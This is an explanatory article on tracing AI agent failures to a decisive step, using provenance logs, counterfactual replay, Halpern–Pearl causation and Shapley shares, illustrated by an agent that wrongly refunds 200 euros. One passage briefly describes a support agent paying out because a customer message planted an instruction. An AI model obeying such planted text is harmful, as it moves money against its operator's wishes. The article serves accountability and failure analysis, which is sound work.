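# Provenance Records and Causal Tracing for Finding the Decisive Step in an AI System's Decision

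## What is being traced, and why look for one step

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling software tools, reading what they return and choosing what to do next, sometimes over hundreds of steps. When an agent pays out the wrong sum or deletes the wrong file, somebody usually has to explain how it happened. Two kinds of technique help. Provenance records show what the system produced, what it was produced from, which component produced it and on whose behalf. Causal tracing, in the broad sense, tests which of those things made a difference by changing one of them and watching the result. An evaluator can use both to look for the decisive step, meaning the step that determined the outcome under a stated definition. Several definitions are in use, and the decisive step can differ between them.

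### A refund of 200 euros

Imagine a shop that lets an agent handle customer support. A customer complains about a damaged lamp, and under the shop's current policy 40 euros should go back. The agent does the following:

1. It reads the customer's ticket.
2. It looks up the order.
3. It opens a refund policy, which happens to be an outdated version.
4. It writes, in its reasoning, that a full refund is due.
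5. It issues 200 euros instead of 40.
6. It sends the customer a confirmation.

A run is one complete execution, from instruction to outcome. A step is a part of the run that an evaluator could change separately. The trace is the recorded sequence of steps, inputs and results.

The machinery under these steps is repetitive. The developer's instructions, the descriptions of the available tools and everything that has happened so far make up the context, which is the text the model has to go on. A surrounding program, the harness, sends the context to the model. The model's reply may contain a tool call, a request to run some piece of software, such as a payment function with the amount filled in. The harness runs it, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, writes the whole thing as

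τ = [s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y]

where aₖ is the action at step k, oₖ is the result that the tool returns, and y is a score between 0 and 1 for the outcome. The state sₖ is exactly what the model decides from at step k: instructions, tool descriptions and the full message history.

The outcome here is the 200 euros that left the shop's account. The confirmation in step 6 is not the outcome, because it would have read the same if the payment had failed. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) makes this distinction with a flight booking. The agent may say at the end that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

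*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) also distinguishes three things that exist at any moment of a run: the state of the environment (the order database, the bank balance), the state of the running process (including its position in a stream of random numbers) and the history that the agent can see. If the agent has refunded 200 euros and someone edits the visible history after step 5 to show a refund of 40, the other 160 are still gone. Such mismatches can themselves cause harm, according to the title of *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026).

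### Why the same run can go differently twice

Given the same ticket tomorrow, the agent may refund 40 euros, and this variation is partly by design. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. In Shah's notation, the action is a random draw, aₖ ~ π(· | sₖ), where π gives the model's probability of choosing each action in state sₖ.

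A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. At temperature zero the software always takes the likeliest token, so runs should be identical, but they often differ when a provider hosts the model for many customers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) casts doubt on the usual explanation, parallel arithmetic on graphics chips, because the same matrix multiplication repeated a thousand times on the same data gives results that agree to the last bit. The main cause, in the passage that Willison (2025) quotes, is the load on the server. Providers process requests in batches whose size varies with traffic, and a different batch size can change the rounding. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that minor rounding differences in early tokens can grow into different chains of reasoning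 and different answers.

An agent's surroundings vary too. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point to noisy or incomplete tool outputs and to side effects on outside services. As a result, agents are less consistent than a single success rate suggests. Anthropic calculates that an agent that gets a task right 75% of the time gets it right three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

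A trace is one sample of the agent's behavior, so if an evaluator changes something, runs the agent again and gets 40 euros, the change may not have caused that result.

### What came from what, and what would have happened otherwise

*PROV-DM* (2013), a data model from the web standards body W3C, gives the standard definition of provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing a piece of data or a thing. A good log holds all of this information. For the refund, it would show, roughly, that the payment came from the tool call in step 5, that the amount in that call came from the sentence in step 4, and that the agent wrote that sentence with the ticket, the order and the old policy in its context.

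Causation is a separate question. *Why so? or Why no?* (2009), a paper on explaining database answers, states the most common idea of a cause in the form "if X had not occurred, Y would not have occurred". It traces this idea to David Hume and, in modern times, the philosopher David Lewis. Philosophers call such a sentence a counterfactual because it concerns something that did not happen. In the agent's case, the counterfactual question is whether it would have paid 200 euros if it had opened the current policy.

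Even a perfect log of the original run can't establish whether the policy caused the 200-euro refund, because two different agents could have produced the same log, line for line. One reads the policy and follows it, while the other pays in full whenever a customer sounds angry enough, regardless of the policy. If we rerun both with the current policy, the first refunds 40 euros and the second still refunds 200.

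A complete and correct record of the values in a process may not be enough to work out what would have happened if one of them had been different. *Causality and the Semantics of Provenance* (Cheney, 2010) gives an arithmetic example. If a process computes Y = X + 1 and then Z = Y × 2, starting from X = 3 produces the record 3, 4, 8. Had Y been 10, Z would have been 20. But a process that computed Z = Y + 4 in the second step would have produced the same record, and with Y at 10 its Z would have been 14.

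Setting Y to 10 by hand is an intervention. In the causal models that Cheney borrows from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, an intervention fixes one variable at a chosen value, overriding whatever normally determines it, and lets the rest of the process run as usual. To intervene in an agent's run, the evaluator changes one thing, keeps everything before it the same, and observes the outcome. In the refund case, the evaluator could return to the moment before the policy arrives, give the agent the current version, and let it continue.

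Since runs vary, the comparison has to be between probabilities. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, define the causal contribution of a party p to a harm ω in a run τ as

κ(p, ω, τ) = Pr[ω | τ] − Pr[ω | τ₋ₚ]

where τ₋ₚ is the run with that party's relevant decisions removed or neutralised and other conditions held fixed as far as that makes sense. Say the party is whoever left the old policy in the folder. If the agent overpays in 90 of 100 continuations with the old policy and in 5 of 100 with the new one, the estimate is 0.85. Hu and colleagues call κ a theoretical anchor, which seems right: nobody ever observes the run that didn't happen, and all an evaluator can do is approximate it.

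A richer log might not remove the need for experiments. Cheney doubts that "record everything" has a clear meaning, since it could cover every function call, every machine instruction, or even facts about the programmer's day. The opposite extreme is to store only the program and its inputs. This allows reruns with altered inputs, but Cheney considers it nearly useless as an explanation for ordinary users.

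Following the links in a provenance graph backwards does not help much either. Starting from the payment, it leads to the sentence, the policy, the order and the ticket, without showing which of them caused the payment. In Cheney's formal setting, this procedure finds every actual cause, but it may also return many items that are not causes. More fundamentally, deciding whether something is an actual cause, as Pearl and Joseph Halpern define it, is NP-hard even when every variable is either true or false, so no known method does it quickly in all cases. Rules that follow links do run quickly, so they cannot correctly identify actual causes in every case unless P equals NP.

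*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes between using a document and depending on it. A step *uses* a document if the harness supplied it, which the log shows directly. A step *depends on* the document if it would have gone differently with the document absent or changed, and establishing that requires a replay, a removal or a comparable test. A step may use ten documents and depend on only one. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents that keeps detailed links among its records, calls some of these links causal but claims only that they encode structural relations. People and machines reading a finished transcript can't observe dependence directly either. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that a label assigned by reading cannot separate a cause of failure from something that merely occurs alongside it.

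Provenance is still needed because it gives an evaluator definite candidates to intervene on. The causes of a result are often among its recorded sources, as *Why so? or Why no?* observes for databases.

### The case for one step

Lewis's *Causal Explanation* (1986) argues that explaining an event means giving *some* of the facts about how it was caused, not all of them. This is the best reply to a sceptic who says that if the refund has a long history, the honest explanation is the whole history. Lewis's example is a car crash. The icy road, the bald tyre, the drunk driver, the blind corner and the approaching car all caused it. Each of these had its own causes, and the history also includes the availability of petrol and the birth of the driver's paternal grandmother. Nobody could know all of this, let alone convey it, so every explanation ever given has been partial.

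So when one person blames the tyre and another the drink, Lewis thinks they may agree entirely about what happened but differ over which part of the history matters for some inquiry. That part could be the most remarkable, the easiest to remedy, or the one that deserves blame. In the refund case, an engineer who can delete an old file will want to know about step 3, while somebody from the payments team might care more that nothing in step 5 stopped a payment five times too large.

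There is also a practical reason to look for one step. Lewis says that one way to explain badly is to give people more information than they can handle, or to give it in a jumble. Handing over a full agent trace can easily do this. Huo and colleagues describe long tasks whose traces exceed a hundred thousand tokens, most of them irrelevant to any given failure, and runs of 50 to 200 steps in which a wrong decision at step 7 becomes visible only at step 50. Such a trace accurately describes what happened but doesn't explain the failure. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* uses a guidebook's description of a bird's appearance as its example of something "merely descriptive".

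Lewis's most useful device for choosing which part of a causal history to report is the contrastive question, a "why" with a "rather than" attached. Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford or Uppsala or Wellington, because Monash University invited him. His fondness for good philosophy and plenty of trains was also a cause, but it would have been just as much a cause of going to any of the other places, so it drops out. The same test applies to the refund. If we ask why the agent paid 200 euros rather than 40, the ticket and the order drop out, since both would also have been in the history of a correct refund. The outdated policy and the sentence written from it stay in. But if we ask why the agent paid at all, rather than passing the case to a human, the version of the policy may hardly matter, and the developer's instructions, which let the agent make payments on its own, become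 the part worth reporting.

Chance limits what can be explained. Suppose that, from the same context, the model writes "full refund" six times in ten and "partial refund" the other four. Nothing before the draw explains why this run got "full" rather than "partial", because the two histories are identical up to that point. Lewis accepts this for all chance events. The software's random numbers are usually only pseudo-random, so strictly there is a difference to find, but a seed value would not be a satisfying explanation. We can still explain why the chance of "full" was as high as six in ten. Lewis counts something as a cause if the effect would have been much less probable without it, and the old policy may well meet that condition.

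Philosophers still disagree about how deeply explanation depends on the asker. Lewis saw nothing special in this dependence, since a speaker fits information to a listener in the same way whether the subject is a causal history or Melbourne's tram network. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) objects to leaving such matters outside the theory of explanation, and criticizes even philosophers who recommend causal information for its usefulness for doing so. The disagreement makes little difference to someone choosing among six steps, because on either view the question being asked has to be settled before the search begins. An explanation may name one cause, but nothing in Lewis's thesis guarantees that one cause stands out, and he adds that there is no single right way to divide a causal history into parts.

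### Four places to search

How a run is divided into steps matters because a decisive step can occur at several levels of the same run. The most obvious candidates are actions, such as opening the wrong file or making the payment. Shah discusses a similar case, in which a support agent issues a refund because the customer's message contains a planted instruction to do so, and warns against blaming the call that moves the money. That call only carries out what the agent had decided one step earlier.

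An evaluator can also search the text that the agent read. One paragraph of the old policy or a furious sentence in the ticket may have caused the harm. To find out, the evaluator edits the text and lets the agent choose how to act on the edited version.

The decisive step could also be in the agent's written reasoning, where the obvious candidate is the sentence saying that a full refund is due. Wang and colleagues point out that a model's stated reasoning is text it produced, not an observation of the computation behind it. A model can cite a passage that it did not use. An intervention is again needed to tell whether the sentence influenced the payment or merely accompanied it.

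Finally, researchers can examine the model's internal states, the large arrays of numbers it computes on the way to each token. They can overwrite some of these numbers partway through a computation and see whether the output changes. This method gets closest to the mechanism, but it requires access to the model's internals, which a business that rents its model from a provider usually lacks.

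## Choosing a definition of the decisive step

Three steps of the refund run are good candidates for the decisive one: opening the outdated policy (step 3), concluding that a full refund was due (step 4) and paying the 200 euros (step 5). Researchers' definitions sound similar but can lead to different answers for the same run.

Suppose an evaluator can return the run to the moment just before any step, let the agent choose again there, and let it carry on to the end. Repeating this many times from each step gives the following chances of the wrong refund (the figures are invented):

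| The agent chooses again from | Chance of the wrong refund |
|---|---|
| step 1, reading the ticket | 0.30 |
| step 2, looking up the order | 0.30 |
| step 3, opening a policy | 0.30 |
| step 4, writing its conclusion | 0.60 |
| step 5, issuing the refund | 0.98 |
| step 6, confirming | 1.00 |

These numbers fit a simple explanation. The agent almost never overpays when it has the current policy open. It opens the old policy about half the time and overpays in 60% of those cases, so its overall rate of overpayment is 0.30. Once it has written that a full refund is due, it pays the 200 euros 98% of the time.

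### The earliest error

The simplest test is the counterfactual test, which lawyers call the but-for test. A step passes if a different action there would have led to a different outcome. Steps 3, 4 and 5 all pass, because the agent could have opened the current policy, concluded that 40 euros was due, or paid 40 euros. The test is therefore more useful for finding candidate steps than for choosing between them.

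*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) turns it into a score. For each step of a failed run, a language model proposes K small corrections (three in the experiments), and the step scores 1 if at least one of them turns failure into success, and 0 otherwise. The method keeps the working correction that changes the least text. In most of the repaired runs, only one or two steps scored 1. But when an agent's behavior varies, a step can easily score 1 by chance. A pointless rewording of step 1 in the refund run would be followed by a correct refund 70% of the time, so the chance that at least one of three such rewordings appears to work is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%.

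Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, give the definition that much later work starts from. They also introduced Who&When, a collection of failure logs from 127 systems in which several agents work together. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ[i,t] be the run after someone replaces agent i's mistaken action at time t with a correct one. Then

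Δ(i,t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ[i,t]) = 0, and otherwise Δ(i,t) = 0

(i\*, t\*) = arg min t, over all pairs (i,t) with Δ(i,t) = 1

A mistake is a decisive error if correcting it turns failure into success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest is the decisive error. For the refund, that is step 3. Steps 1 and 2 don't qualify because reading the ticket and looking up the order were not mistakes. This condition matters because choosing again at step 1 also cuts the chance of overpayment to 0.30, but only by giving the agent another chance to open the right policy. Shah warns that redoing an irrelevant early step also redoes the important later one.

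The definition also depends on what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues assume that the later actions are adjusted to be correct too. Taken literally, this assumption makes the earliest mistake of any kind decisive. If the agent had misspelled the customer's name at step 1, fixing the spelling and doing everything afterwards correctly would produce the right refund, so the misspelling would be the decisive error. *ReCast* (2026) uses a better version, in which the system itself continues from the corrected action and may make further mistakes.

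We can also freeze the later steps instead of redoing them. *When Failures Propagate* (2026), which studies agents that look up documents in several rounds, compares the two procedures and finds that they can credit different steps. If we swap in the current policy at step 3 but keep the sentence "a full refund is due", the agent still pays 200 euros and step 3 gets no credit.

Some researchers look for where a failure began, whether or not the agent could have recovered. *SearchAuditor* (2026) instructs annotators to mark the step that set the wrong path, not the last chance to fix it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the origin of a failure, defined as the earliest harmful deviation, from the step whose correction would have avoided the failure, which may come later.

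### The point after which it was too late

*AgentRx* (2026) treats the failure that made recovery impossible as the decisive step. One of its examples is a Who&When log originally labeled as the fault of a web-browsing agent that could not reliably open some documents. *AgentRx* instead blames another agent, which saved a file to the wrong path, so everything afterwards relied on data that did not exist.

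"Impossible" may mean impossible for any agent or hopeless for this particular one. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, use the first, stricter meaning. They work out the database state that a correct run would produce, then look for the agent's first change after which the correct actions can no longer produce that state. In the refund run, this is the payment at step 5. Some failures have no such step. If the agent had given up and passed the customer to a human, the correct refund would still have been possible. In such cases, Naagarajan and Streif label the moment of giving up as the decisive step only by convention.

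Shah's point of commitment is the latest step at which having the agent choose again measurably changes the outcome, so it depends on the agent's own behavior. The original run ended in overpayment. Choosing again lowers the chance of overpayment by 0.70 at steps 1 to 3, by 0.40 at step 4, by 0.02 at step 5 and by nothing at step 6. About one in fifty replays from step 5 would end well, which is too few to distinguish the effect from zero on Shah's test, so the point of commitment is step 4. A careful agent could still have paid 40 euros at step 5, but this one almost never does. A few hundred replays would make the effect at step 5 measurable and move the point of commitment there, so an evaluator should decide in advance the smallest effect that counts.

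Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, start from the chance of success, V(hₜ), when the agent continues from the history hₜ that exists after step t. The loss at a step, and its share of the total, are

Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ) and ρₜ = Δₜ / V(h₀)

In the refund run, V starts at 0.70, falls to 0.40 after step 3, to 0.02 after step 4 and to 0 after step 5. The losses are 0.30, 0.38 and 0.02, and their shares, 43%, 54% and 3%, add up to one, as they must in any failed run. Shen and colleagues call the step with the largest loss decisive, which here is step 4. They define three other points on the same curve:

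- The onset is the first statistically detectable drop, at step 3.
- The point of no return is where the chance of success falls below a small threshold (they use 0.15) and stays there, which happens after step 4.
- The restart point is where starting afresh first beats continuing by some margin. After step 3, a fresh start succeeds with probability 0.70 and continuing with 0.40.

A step can look harmless even when the success rate drops sharply after it. In one real case from their experiments, a coding agent working on a bug in a plotting library ran a file search at step 6, which turned its attention to the wrong part of the code. Nine of 32 continuations from before the search succeeded, compared with none of 32 from after it.

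However, a small change in one probability can change which step has the largest drop. If the chance of overpayment from step 4 had been 0.65 instead of 0.60, the losses at steps 3 and 4 would have been 0.35 and 0.33, and step 3 would have been decisive. The shares would hardly have changed, so I would trust them more than the label "decisive".

### The step where one repair works best

A developer may not care where the failure began if a change somewhere else would fix it. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, define the net gain of replacing action aₜ with a′ as

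R(t, a′) = p(hₜ, a′) − p(hₜ, aₜ)

where hₜ is here the history just before the action, and p is the chance that the run succeeds when the agent takes the given action and then continues. They subtract the second term because the original action might also have led to success on another try.

Opening the current policy at step 3 raises the chance of success from 0.40 to nearly one, a gain of about 0.6. Writing "40 euros is due" at step 4 gains about 0.96, if the agent follows that sentence as faithfully as it followed the wrong one. Paying 40 euros at step 5 gains 1.00. The latest repair is therefore the best, because the original run has no chance of success by then and the repair's whole chance of success counts as gain. This result is not very informative. In their customer-service experiments, Liao and Liang consider only repairs before the agent's first wrong change to the database. With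 the same restriction, the best repair for the refund is at step 4.

The decisive step also depends on which model continues after the repair. In one simulated household task, the best repair was to go to the fridge at step 0 for a small model but at step 20 for a larger one, because the larger model already succeeded from step 0 without help. Across a set of such tasks, the best step to repair was the same for both models in 32% of runs. Two separate halves of the small model's replays agreed on the best step in 62% of runs, so chance explains some of the mismatch between the models but not all of it.

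### Who needs which answer

The engineer who can delete the old file still wants to know about step 3, and the payments team wants to know about step 5. Step 4 matters most to someone building a monitor that interrupts the agent, because letting the agent try again after that step rarely helps.

*Actual Causality Canvas*, by Ibrahim, Klesel and colleagues, makes a similar division for accidents involving drones, aircraft and other systems. To establish liability, investigators include people among the causes and ask how responsible each cause was. To prevent future accidents, they need to find every set of conditions that would be enough to produce the harm, including ones that did not occur this time. An explanation for a user should say why one thing happened instead of another.

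### Two causes that each suffice

All the definitions so far change one step at a time, which can miss causes when either of two is enough to produce the outcome. Suppose the developer's instructions contain a leftover line promising full refunds for damaged goods, and either this line or the old policy is enough to make the agent pay 200 euros. If we replace only the policy or delete only the line, the agent still overpays because of the other text, so by the but-for test neither text caused the overpayment.

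*CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) measured this problem in a simulated payment business where messages between systems arrive late or get lost. The agents were fixed programs, not language models, so every replay was exact. In 126 episodes, Sharma planted two faults that did harm only together, and repairing one message at a time identified a planted cause every time. In another 70, either fault alone was enough to do harm, and the same method never succeeded. Searching for the smallest set of messages whose joint repair removed the loss worked in both groups.

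The but-for test also fails when one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. In a standard philosophical example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. Suzy's throw broke the bottle, but it fails the test because the bottle would have broken without it.

### The Halpern–Pearl definition

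Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl built their definition of actual causation, meaning what caused a particular event, to handle such cases. It begins with a causal model M: a list of variables, with an equation for each that gives its value in terms of others. A context u fixes everything that comes from outside the model. In the version that Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, recommends, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ if three conditions hold:

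1. Both X = x and φ actually happened.
2. There is some other value x′ for X, and some set W of other variables, such that φ would not have happened if X had been x′ while the variables in W kept the values w that they actually had. In symbols, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
3. X contains nothing superfluous. Without this condition, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, then so did dropping a cigarette and sneezing.

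When W is empty, the second condition is the but-for test, so every but-for cause is an actual cause. The definition extends that test by allowing other variables to be held at their actual values.

For the bottle, the model needs variables for who throws and whose rock hits. Suzy's rock hits if she throws. Billy's hits if he throws and Suzy's has not hit. The bottle shatters if either rock hits. If Suzy doesn't throw and "Billy's rock hits" is held at its actual value, "no", the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. If instead Billy doesn't throw, Suzy's rock still hits and the bottle shatters whatever we choose for W, so Billy's throw is not a cause.

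An agent's run has the same structure if a nightly script would have paid the 200 euros if the agent had not paid first. In the actual run, the script stayed idle. If we keep it idle and change the agent's payment, the overpayment disappears, so the agent's payment caused it.

The 2015 version treats the old policy and the leftover line together as the cause, and each text as part of it, because the outcome changes only if both change. The two earlier versions of the definition let us set other variables to values they did not have, so we can suppose the line is gone and find that the policy then matters. Each text is therefore a cause in its own right, but these versions need an extra condition to avoid counting Billy as a cause. Halpern knows of no convincing way to prove that one definition is right, and thinks the best anyone can do is show that a definition is useful.

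### Degrees and shares of responsibility

Being a cause is all or nothing, but Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a degree. If X is a cause of the outcome, its degree of responsibility is

1 / (1 + k)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on X alone. If X is not a cause, the degree is 0. Say three agents vote on whether to pay 200 euros, and the majority decides. If the vote is 2–1 in favor, either "yes" voter could have prevented the payment by switching, so k = 0 and each has degree 1. If it is 3–0, one other agent must switch before any single vote matters, so k = 1 and each has degree 1/2. In Chockler and Halpern's own example, an 11–0 election victory gives each voter 1/6.

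These degrees are not shares of a total, since each of the three voters in the 3–0 vote has degree 1/2. Chockler and Halpern also separate responsibility from blame, which depends on what the actor knew. Suppose ten marksmen fire, only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each has degree of blame 1/10. Neither number measures moral responsibility, because the definitions leave out the actor's intentions and alternatives.

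An evaluator who wants shares that add up can use the Shapley value, a rule for dividing a joint result among contributors. Suppose one agent wrongly proposes the 200 euros and a second agent, whose approval is required, wrongly approves it. Undoing either error prevents the overpayment, so one-step tests give each error an effect of 1, and the effects add up to 2 for a single overpayment. If we start instead from a run in which both agents act correctly and make only one of them err, no overpayment occurs, so each effect is 0.

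The Shapley value averages over these situations. Let v(S) be the chance of the bad outcome when we hold the steps in S at their original, wrong actions and leave the others free. With n steps, the share of step i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. The weight is the fraction of possible orderings in which exactly the steps in S come before i. For the proposal and the approval, with free steps going right, v is 0 for the empty set and for either step alone, and 1 for both. There are two orderings. If the proposal comes first, it adds 0 and the approval adds 1; if the approval comes first, it adds 0 and the proposal adds 1. Each step averages (0 + 1)/2 = 1/2, and the shares add up to the one overpayment.

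Shah tested this on an artificial system in which two steps cause failure only jointly and each goes wrong again with probability 0.3 when redone. Redoing both leaves a 0.09 chance of failure, so 0.91 remains to be divided between them. Holding one wrong step in place raises the chance of failure from 0.09 to 0.30, and holding the other as well raises it to 1. Each step therefore contributes 0.21 in one ordering and 0.70 in the other, or 0.455 on average. Shah's estimates from simulated runs were 0.44 and 0.45. Changing one step at a time and running forward would give effects of 0.91 for the earlier step and 0.70 for the later one, a total of 1.61. Shen and colleagues' method gives shares that add up to 0.91, but it uses only the order in which the steps happened, so it would assign the later step more than three quarters of that total.

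An even split can hide something important, however. If either of two causes is enough, the Shapley value again gives each 1/2:

| | Failure needs both causes | Either cause is enough |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | both count | neither counts |
| Halpern–Pearl, 2015 version | two causes | one cause with two parts |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

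A developer would want to know which column applies, because preventing the failure takes one repair in the first case and two in the second.

### Why people call one condition "the cause"

When people explain an event, they usually name fewer causes than a correct list would include. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) discusses an example from the philosopher Germund Hesslow, in which someone drops a lit cigarette in the hay and a barn burns down. The fire also needed oxygen, dry hay and a lack of sprinklers, but people name the cigarette as the cause.

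The legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré explained such choices by separating causes from mere conditions. They held that we typically call something the cause when it departs from the normal course of things or is a deliberate human act. Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe have argued that moral and social norms affect these judgments as well as statistical ones. If a professor and an assistant both take pens from a desk, only assistants are allowed to, and the pens run out, people are more inclined to say that the professor caused the shortage than that the assistant did.

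Formal definitions of causation also need some judgment about what is normal. If a bodyguard puts an antidote in a cup of coffee that nobody has poisoned, the older versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition count the antidote as a cause of the drinker's survival, because it would have mattered if the coffee had been poisoned. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, treats results that clash with intuition as a serious defect and adds a theory of what is normal. In a later form of this idea, a contingency counts only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. A poisoned cup is arguably less normal than an unpoisoned one, so the antidote would not count as a cause.

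Hesslow's own account relies on comparison. To explain why one thing has a property that others lack, we look for a factor that meets two conditions: the others would have had the property too if the factor had been present, and this one would not have had it without the factor. Oxygen fails the first condition because other barns contain oxygen and don't burn. The cigarette meets both. In the refund run, the agent's permission to make payments also fails the first condition, because yesterday's correct refunds needed it too.

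Miller distinguishes two kinds of comparison. We can ask why the agent paid 200 euros rather than a hypothetical 40, or why it paid 200 today but 40 last week, where both payments happened. An evaluator who has a successful run of the same task can make the second kind of comparison by looking for differences between the two traces.

The contrast can also settle which of the three steps to name. If we ask why the agent overpaid today when it opened the current policy last week and paid correctly, the answer is step 3. If we ask why it overpaid when other runs with the same old policy in view did not, the answer is what it wrote at step 4. If we ask why the money has left the account rather than just being promised in the agent's notes, the answer is step 5.

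### Whether the choice is arbitrary

One objection to this flexibility is that if the answer depends on the question, people can choose the question that suits them. The payments team will ask about the outdated policy, the people who maintain the policies will ask why nobody had to approve the payment, and each group will find the decisive step in the other's work.

Choosing the definition doesn't let them choose which step meets it. No reasonable definition makes step 6 decisive, because the money has already gone by then, whatever the agent writes to the customer. If the payments team claims that the current policy would have prevented the overpayment, replays with that policy can prove the claim wrong.

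In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) accepts that something can be a cause in one model and not in another, and regards this as an advantage. The dispute then becomes which model better represents the relevant parts of the world, which is what people already argue about in court. I find this only partly reassuring, because whoever builds the model can leave things out. Halpern points out that a model cannot show that smoking caused someone's cancer unless it has a variable for smoking. In Sharma's experiments, a method that could change only the agent's actions identified the agent as the cause in every episode where the true cause was a message fault, and attributed more than $114,000 in losses to the agent. An evaluator therefore has to defend both the definition and the list of possible causes.

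Another standard for judging explanations does not depend on who benefits. *Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) builds on the philosopher James Woodward's view that an explanation should tell us how the outcome would have changed under different conditions. Beckers adds that it should also tell us what we must leave alone. In one of his examples, a bank tells a loan applicant that an income of 50,000 and an initial deposit of 25,000 are enough. The applicant then spends 20,000 of the savings, and the bank refuses the loan. The bank's explanation was correct only if the savings were not spent. Similarly, "the current policy would have prevented the overpayment" is good advice to the shop only if the agent's instructions contain no leftover promise of a full refund.

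## Recording the run

To test whether a leftover promise of full refunds caused the overpayment, an evaluator can delete that line from the agent's instructions and let the agent choose again. This requires a record of the instructions and everything else in the run, because the evaluator has to keep everything except that line the same.

### What a later test needs

For the refund run, a useful record would contain the following:

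| What to save | Why |
|---|---|
| The exact text sent to the model at each step | The evaluator has to edit this text, so a summary of it won't do |
| Model version and sampling settings, such as temperature | A provider can change the model behind a name, and the new model might pay 40 euros for reasons unrelated to the policy |
| The model's full output | It contains the sentence from step 4 and the payment request |
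| Tool arguments and results | The policy folder may hold different files by the time anyone investigates |
| Memory reads and writes | The agent may have noted "damaged goods get full refunds" while handling another customer |
| Delegation between agents | If one agent passed the case to another, the error may be in the instructions it passed on |
| State of the environment | A payment request in the log doesn't prove that the money moved |
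| Time and identity | They show which policy was current at step 3 and who could have replaced the old one |

Exact replay needs further details, such as the random seed.

*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to collect most of this. It is a design, not yet implemented, for recording and investigating systems of several agents. Its recorders would sit at five points that an agent can't avoid if it is to have any effect: calls to the model, calls to tools, messages to other agents, writes to memory, and delegations.

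Permissions also change during a run, and ordinary logs often don't show how. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes four types of record: interactions with users, actions, delegations, and changes in authorization. In one example, a user's approval extends an agent's permission from reading a calendar to reading and writing it. Put in order, these records show what the agent was allowed to do at any moment. In the shop's case, they would show whether the agent could pay 200 euros without approval at the time, and whether somebody had raised its limit that morning. The proposal is an early draft from May 2026, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It uses placeholder field names and was due to expire on 19 November.

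To help assign responsibility, Hu and colleagues would also record what each party knew, or should have known, before the harm. If a coworker had told the person in charge of the policy folder that the file was out of date, that message belongs in the record, even though the agent never saw it.

### How much the inputs help

Many logs record agents' outputs but omit their inputs. Who&When, the collection of failure logs described earlier, is one example. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 184 of its failures and judged that in at least 21% of them, a developer could not reliably find the responsible agent and step from the outputs alone. The missing inputs include each agent's role description, the part of the history it could see, and any text that the harness inserted before calling the model. Without them, it is hard to tell whether an agent reasoned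 badly or never received the information it needed.

Chen and colleagues built TraceElephant, a new collection of failed runs, to measure the difference. They ran three systems: Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team of agents for each task; Magentic-One, which has a fixed team under a coordinator; and SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software. A small program between each system and its language model saved every request and response. Of the 380 runs, 220 failed and went into the collection.

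Three people with experience debugging such systems read the complete traces and marked the component and step responsible. They defined the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure became inevitable, taking into account each component's job. If one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through, the decisive step is the failed check. Before discussing their answers, they agreed moderately well on the step (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement) and somewhat better on the component (0.72).

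A language model then tried to find the same components and steps, with different parts of the record hidden. "Metadata" here means the task, the agents' setup, and the system's design and code.

| What the judge saw | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and metadata | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Outputs, inputs and metadata | 66% | 30% |

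The full record raised accuracy in identifying the decisive step by 13 percentage points. The abstract's figure of "up to 76%" is the same gain in relative terms. Inputs and metadata helped more together than their separate effects would suggest, perhaps because knowing what an agent was told is more useful when you know what it was supposed to do.

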